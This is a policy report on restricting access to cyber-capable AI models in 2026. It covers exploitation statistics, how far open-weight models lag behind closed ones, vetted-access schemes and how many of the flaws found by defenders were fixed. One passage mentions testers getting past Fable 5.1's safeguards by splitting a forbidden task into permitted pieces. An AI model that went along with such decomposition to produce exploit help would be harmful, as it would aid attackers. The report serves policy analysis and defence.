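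Defenders' use of AI to find flaws may also explain some of the increase. Companies and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August, which gave attackers about twice as many published flaws to work from. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the year's disclosures, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But when an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a BeyondTrust remote-access product, one group was exploiting it within four days of the announcement and five more within a week.

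Zero-days are closer to what vetted access is supposed to prevent, and they jumped to 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The average for the other seven months was about nine. Fable 5 had been back on sale for a month by then, but one high month is weak evidence that broad access caused the increase. A steady rate of nine or ten a month would almost never produce 22 by chance, though attackers often use several zero-days in one campaign, and an old attack enters the count only when somebody notices it. Google's researchers caution that monthly totals are small enough for vendors' disclosure schedules or a spike in one campaign to move them, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

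The speed of exploitation is even harder to connect with access. Rapid7, a security company, found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation of serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after Fable 5's return. Two industry reports put the delay at 63 days in 2018 and about seven days in 2025, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Nearly all of the fall happened before Anthropic announced any Mythos model, though the two reports and Rapid7 measured the delay slightly differently.

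Rapid7 also found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked that quarter. In July the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). There are no equivalent figures from before April to compare these with.

Anthropic's September threat report comes closest to linking misuse with a particular model. Fable and Mythos hardly appear in its cases, which is evidence against a large and immediate rise in misuse after 1 July.

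### What a comparison would need

The 18-day suspension was far too short for its effect to show in these figures. At 18 exploited flaws a month, about ten would be expected in that time, with ordinary variation giving a range of about 5 to 17. If losing Fable 5 had halved exploitation, the expected count would have been five, which could not have been distinguished from ordinary variation. Attackers also still had Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and everything else they had been using, and an intrusion that began in May would have continued through June regardless.

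Over the longer periods, by contrast, too many other things changed. Between April and August, Anthropic's vetted programme grew fourfold, OpenAI released new models, Chinese companies published stronger downloadable ones, and disclosures doubled. Any of these could have increased attacks or held back an increase. Without a group of people who lacked access while everything else stayed the same, nobody can say how many attacks there would have been that summer if Fable 5 had never returned.

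A developer could create a comparison group by first releasing a model to a random half of its accounts. Based on the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, a very rough estimate is 1 attacker per 20,000 users over a year. With five million accounts in each half, each would have 250 attackers over a year, enough to detect a rise of about 25%. Over one month, each would have about 21, and only something like a doubling would be detectable.

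Even this design would measure misuse only on the developer's own service. It couldn't measure attacks in the world, because attackers in both halves would have the same potential victims, and a determined attacker in the excluded half could open another account or buy one.

After the order of 26 June, listed American organisations had Mythos 5 again while some foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for it. Comparing how many flaws each group fixed in that period could give some indication of what defenders lose when access closes, although the groups differed in many other ways.

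### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, for example from a downloadable model. In July 2026, AISI measured how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did no special tuning to improve their performance.

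Those comparisons were with models from before Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, is a better test of whether open models were catching up with the restricted ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with the strongest American models, with the American models' safeguards switched off.

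| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full runs of The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Full working exploits on ExploitBench | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. Its single complete run of The Last Ones means that an open-weight developer had a model that could sometimes finish the test about three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first model of any kind to do so. On CyScenarioBench, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 recorded its first successes there only months after the closed models did. But Kimi K3 hadn't reached the ability that most distinguishes Mythos,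 which is writing full exploits.

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that this claim was premature for exploit writing but closer to true for attacks on small, badly defended networks.

As a rough forecast, an open model should match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Epoch AI, a research group, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cyber benchmarks. If open models trail that trend by four to seven months, they should catch up 11 to 14 months after April 2026. This forecast adds together estimates from two different sets of tests and assumes that the past pace continues, so it could easily be wrong by several months. In June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would have comparable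 models within 6 to 12 months, which covers much the same dates but includes closed models.

Developers of open models can also limit what their models can do. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still beat its predecessor. Such filtering delays hacking ability in open models a little, and only when developers choose to do it.

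Closed models overtake a restricted one as well. In December AISI tested several OpenAI models without their safeguards on its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had limited to about 20 customers in June, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By then OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 to the public with tighter filters, so a stronger model than the restricted one was on general sale within about five months.

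AISI treats the lag of four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can use it. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already known to exploit, according to Moody's figures in Poireault (2026), *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. If the lag is four months, an organisation at that median would take 87 of about 120 days to install a fix, leaving about a month for someone to find the flaw and write the patch.

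## Expert assessments and reports from defenders

The periods of wider and narrower access in 2026 were too short to show whether attacks increase when more people can use a model, so developers and officials still rely on expert judgement about the risks and defenders' reports about the benefits.

### An early grading of access levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made an early structured attempt to collect expert judgement. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) describes six months of working-group meetings, interviews and a survey with people from leading AI companies, think tanks and universities. The participants defined seven levels of access and six kinds of risk, and graded each combination from low to high. The table shows four of the six risks.

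| Level of access | Malicious use | Abilities the developer didn't foresee | Rules nobody can enforce | Reinforcing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| Technical paper only | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low |
| Ordinary API | Low-medium | Low | Low | High |
| API with some view of the model's workings | Medium | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| Download after registering | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium | Medium |
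| Download by anyone | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium |
| Fully open | High | High | High | Medium |

The group also expected humans to be more likely to lose oversight of AI systems as access widened. It thought a careless race between developers would get worse too, if one winner takes the whole market.

The group considered the number of users when grading some risks. An ordinary API got the worst grade for bias because a hosted product like ChatGPT spreads a model's biases to millions of people. Fully open models got a high grade for unforeseen abilities partly because more people would use and alter them. For malicious use, the group considered how much of the model a user could access and change, but not how many users there were. Its grades for malicious use therefore provide little evidence about whether ten million API customers are riskier than ten thousand.

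Brammer acknowledges that the group used its own judgement where the literature had gaps, and that unknowns raised the grades. The group included researchers whose work the study builds on, such as Elizabeth Seger, so its agreement with earlier papers isn't independent support for those papers.

Under the matrix, Fable and Mythos would get the same low-medium grade for malicious use because both are hosted models. The matrix also gives a model that writes working exploits the same grade as a 2023 chatbot. Brammer considered checks on users only for downloads, and expected little from them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests. Checks on users of a hosted model can do more, since the developer can still cut off a user's access.

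Later work mostly agrees that downloadable models carry the most misuse risk. AISI's finding that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise fits the jump in the grades between API access and downloads. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds capability as a factor. It proposes leaving small teaching models open to anyone, requiring identification for stronger research models, and limiting the strongest to vetted organisations whose use is recorded.

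Toh and Jain note that in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later.

### Matching access to the user

Most proposals since 2023 address who should get a capability as well as how dangerous it is. One, called differential access, would give cyber defenders better tools than attackers can get. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to medium-risk ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few defenders. The developer would choose those defenders by how safely they could handle a powerful tool and how much other people depend on them.

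The two tests can conflict. A small water utility may be vital to a town but have nobody who could safely use an exploit-writing model. A trusted operator, such as a government agency, could keep the model and test the utility's systems with it as a service. The utility would learn its weaknesses without having to protect a login that thieves would want.

Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for AI safety also includes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved uses. These proposals are arguments about strategy and don't measure whether organisations with early access suffer fewer break-ins than similar ones without it.

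Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, applies the same idea to single requests. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to help a virus evade immunity might both ask it, so the text alone isn't enough to judge whether answering is safe. A filter can use context from the conversation, but the user can make that up.

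Wybitul would sort answers into categories with different access requirements. Basic biology would stay open to everyone, but users would need to prove their identity to get gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certificate to get details of viral surface proteins. The system would refuse ambiguous requests until the user passed the check. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user.

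This is aimed at the weakness that Trajectory Labs exploited in Fable 5.1, where testers split a forbidden task into permitted pieces. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share of users affected would be larger. If those queries were spread evenly across users, someone who asked 200 questions would have an 82% chance of having to verify at least once (1 − 0.9915^200). But a minority of users probably ask most of the pathogen questions, so the share of users affected should be well below 82%.

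The method would be much more disruptive in cybersecurity. The pieces Trajectory Labs used were ordinary programming requests, and requiring verification for all such requests would mean verifying most programmers.

Wybitul calls his framework a high-level proposal, and nobody had tested the classification methods for this purpose when he wrote. He expects strict checks to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That is plausible for amateurs, but the scientists in Anthropic's September cases had real laboratories and credentials, and some could presumably have provided the certificate.

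### What defenders found

Giving defenders restricted models is meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high.

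The partners' total comes from 33 reports, averaging about 3,900 flaws each, in a programme that had about 200 members by June. Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher. Scaling up from 33 reports to 200 members gives a factor of about six, but this assumes that members who didn't report found as many flaws on average as those who did. Partners with impressive results had more reason to report, and about 150 members joined only in June.

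Little of this appears in public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs, the public identifiers for known flaws, that it could attribute to Anthropic. It put them at roughly 0.5% of all CVEs published this year, which implies a worldwide total of around 88,000, far fewer than the partners' 129,000. Both figures can be right, because companies rarely publish flaws they find in their own internal systems, but outsiders can't check the partners' figure.

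Organizations may also mean different things by "verified." *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The company said the bottleneck was having enough people to check findings. Its partners nevertheless reported more than 20 times as many verified flaws in four months. Big companies have more engineers and know their own code, but some probably relied on lighter or automated checks.

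Severity ratings are uncertain too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings of flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the count of 33,000 is inflated to the same degree, the corrected count would be about 18,500, though partners may have rated their own flaws more carefully.

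Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. This comes closer than the survey to comparing a restricted model with a public one, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. In June, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

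Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses that objection. For each finding, Anthropic first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the report, and releases the report when its disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the company didn't change the report after publishing the hash. Anthropic says withdrawn findings stay listed. The ledger covers only Anthropic's own findings, so it can't be used to check the partners' survey.

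### How many flaws got fixed

There is no public total for how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners patched. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many they had fixed. The best public data are on the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source projects and reported to the volunteers and companies that maintain them.

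| Date (2026) | Flaws counted | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Critical or high only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Late May | All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September | All, without duplicates or withdrawals | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | All, without duplicates or withdrawals | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The May figures come from Techzine and from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the later ones from Garrity's and VulnCheck's analyses of the ledger. The 217 fixes are only 0.6% of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had claimed by November. That comparison is harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them yet.

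Even the 4% is probably too low. In September, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 flaws patched, while its ledger listed 202. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and many of the reports were still recent in November. VulnCheck also sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if people believe that finding flaws isn't enough.

Maintainers would need 13 years to clear the 4,866 reports still open in November at the ledger's average of about 31 fixes a month, or nearly five years at the pace of about 84 a month implied by the dashboard. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, Techzine reported, and serious flaws take two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws.

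Many reports also turn out to need no fix. Of the 7,349 findings in the November ledger, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the total. Anthropic has begun sending unverified findings in bulk to maintainers who ask for them, nearly 5,000 so far. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Poireault reports that Stenberg checked 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims a true-positive rate of 94.2%. Curl may be a hard case, since a heavily examined program has fewer real flaws left to find, but Anthropic's totals don't include the time Stenberg spent on those 19.

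Brammer's group wrote in 2023 that finding more flaws with AI would help defenders only if organisations also reorganised how they handle and fix them. There are some signs of change. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic has urged software makers to release fixes faster and that Oracle has moved to monthly patches for critical flaws.

Records of unfixed flaws are also a liability because they could be stolen. By November, more than 30,000 of Anthropic's findings were not in the public ledger. Many may be false or trivial, but the rest would give a thief a list of real weaknesses to attack.

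So far attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck had identified only two of the 442 CVEs as exploited. In July Garrity judged that advanced AI models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Low exploitation could mean that defenders fixed the flaws first, or that the flaws weren't attractive to attackers. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws based on factors such as how easily they can reach them and what access they gain.

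### How fast to let defenders in

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in April 2026 about how many defenders should have the strongest tools. OpenAI argued for giving access to every defender it could verify. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that comparable abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. It wanted to give the makers of the most widely used software a head start. Its eventual goal was to let users deploy such models safely at scale, once it had developed safeguards that blocked the most dangerous outputs. In June, it planned to give priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

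The argument for OpenAI's position is that attackers also target software that doesn't come from large companies. A partner scanning Linux doesn't help a hospital secure its own booking system. The argument for Anthropic's position is that each new member adds a chance of misuse or a stolen login, while the first 50 bring an unusually large benefit because so many people run their software.

The record on fixes complicates both positions, because the number of defenders matters less than whether they can act on the results. Between September and November, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,654, while fixes rose by 15. Letting more people scan the same open-source code would probably produce more duplicates and a longer queue. Giving access to organisations that own the code they scan should help much more, because they can fix what they find, as Mozilla did.

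Defenders can also get some of the benefit without restricted models. Claude Security, a product that Anthropic built on its publicly sold Opus 4.7, helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to Techzine. That is about ten times as many as the ledger recorded in seven months. The two counts cover different software and probably use different standards of proof, and the first comes from Anthropic itself. Still, the comparison suggests that a company with a long backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities may gain more from a publicly sold model and engineers to apply the fixes than from a place in a vetted programme.

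The companies' positions have since moved closer together. Anthropic now accepts individuals into its lowest tier, and OpenAI now requires stricter approval for its most permissive models.

### Who gets in, and who decides

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are already large and well known. The twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, were all American. Nearly all were big technology companies; the exceptions were a bank, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Amazon, one of the partners, is also a major investor in Anthropic. CX Today reported that British banks were still pushing for access around the time of the June expansion.

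Money adds to the advantage. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the free use runs out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send and $125 per million the model writes. A bank can afford these prices more easily than a volunteer can. Maintainers can apply for access through a separate open-source programme.

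The main reply is that large organisations protect everyone who uses their products. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update benefits as much as a bank in New York. This protection is weaker for software that only one country or industry uses, such as a national payment system from a local supplier, because a foreign partner has no reason to examine it.

Anthropic has also widened eligibility. According to Todd, its Defense Access tier is open to regional hospitals, municipal utilities, small security firms and individual researchers with a record of reported flaws. The requirement for a record still excludes talented newcomers who haven't reported anything yet. Wybitul recognises a similar problem with his certificates, which some countries don't issue, and suggests that developers approve people there by hand in the meantime. Developers would then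 rely most on their own judgement where applicants have the fewest documents to support their case.

A private company that decides which hospitals and security firms get the best tools also has power over their competitors, and it doesn't answer to the people affected. Toh and Jain would rather have an independent body assign the tiers. National AI safety institutes would do the work in each country, and an international standards organisation would publish the criteria. They argue that developers can act quickly but have no independent check on their decisions, while thresholds set by law are authoritative but slow and coarse. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the right place for such work in the medium term.

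Government control can also lead to favouritism. When the US government eased its June export controls, listed American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while some foreign partners waited. An international body might avoid this, but governments would have to accept its decisions about a technology they treat as a matter of national security. Meanwhile, developers could publish how many applicants they turn down, by country and size of organisation, and let someone outside the company hear appeals.
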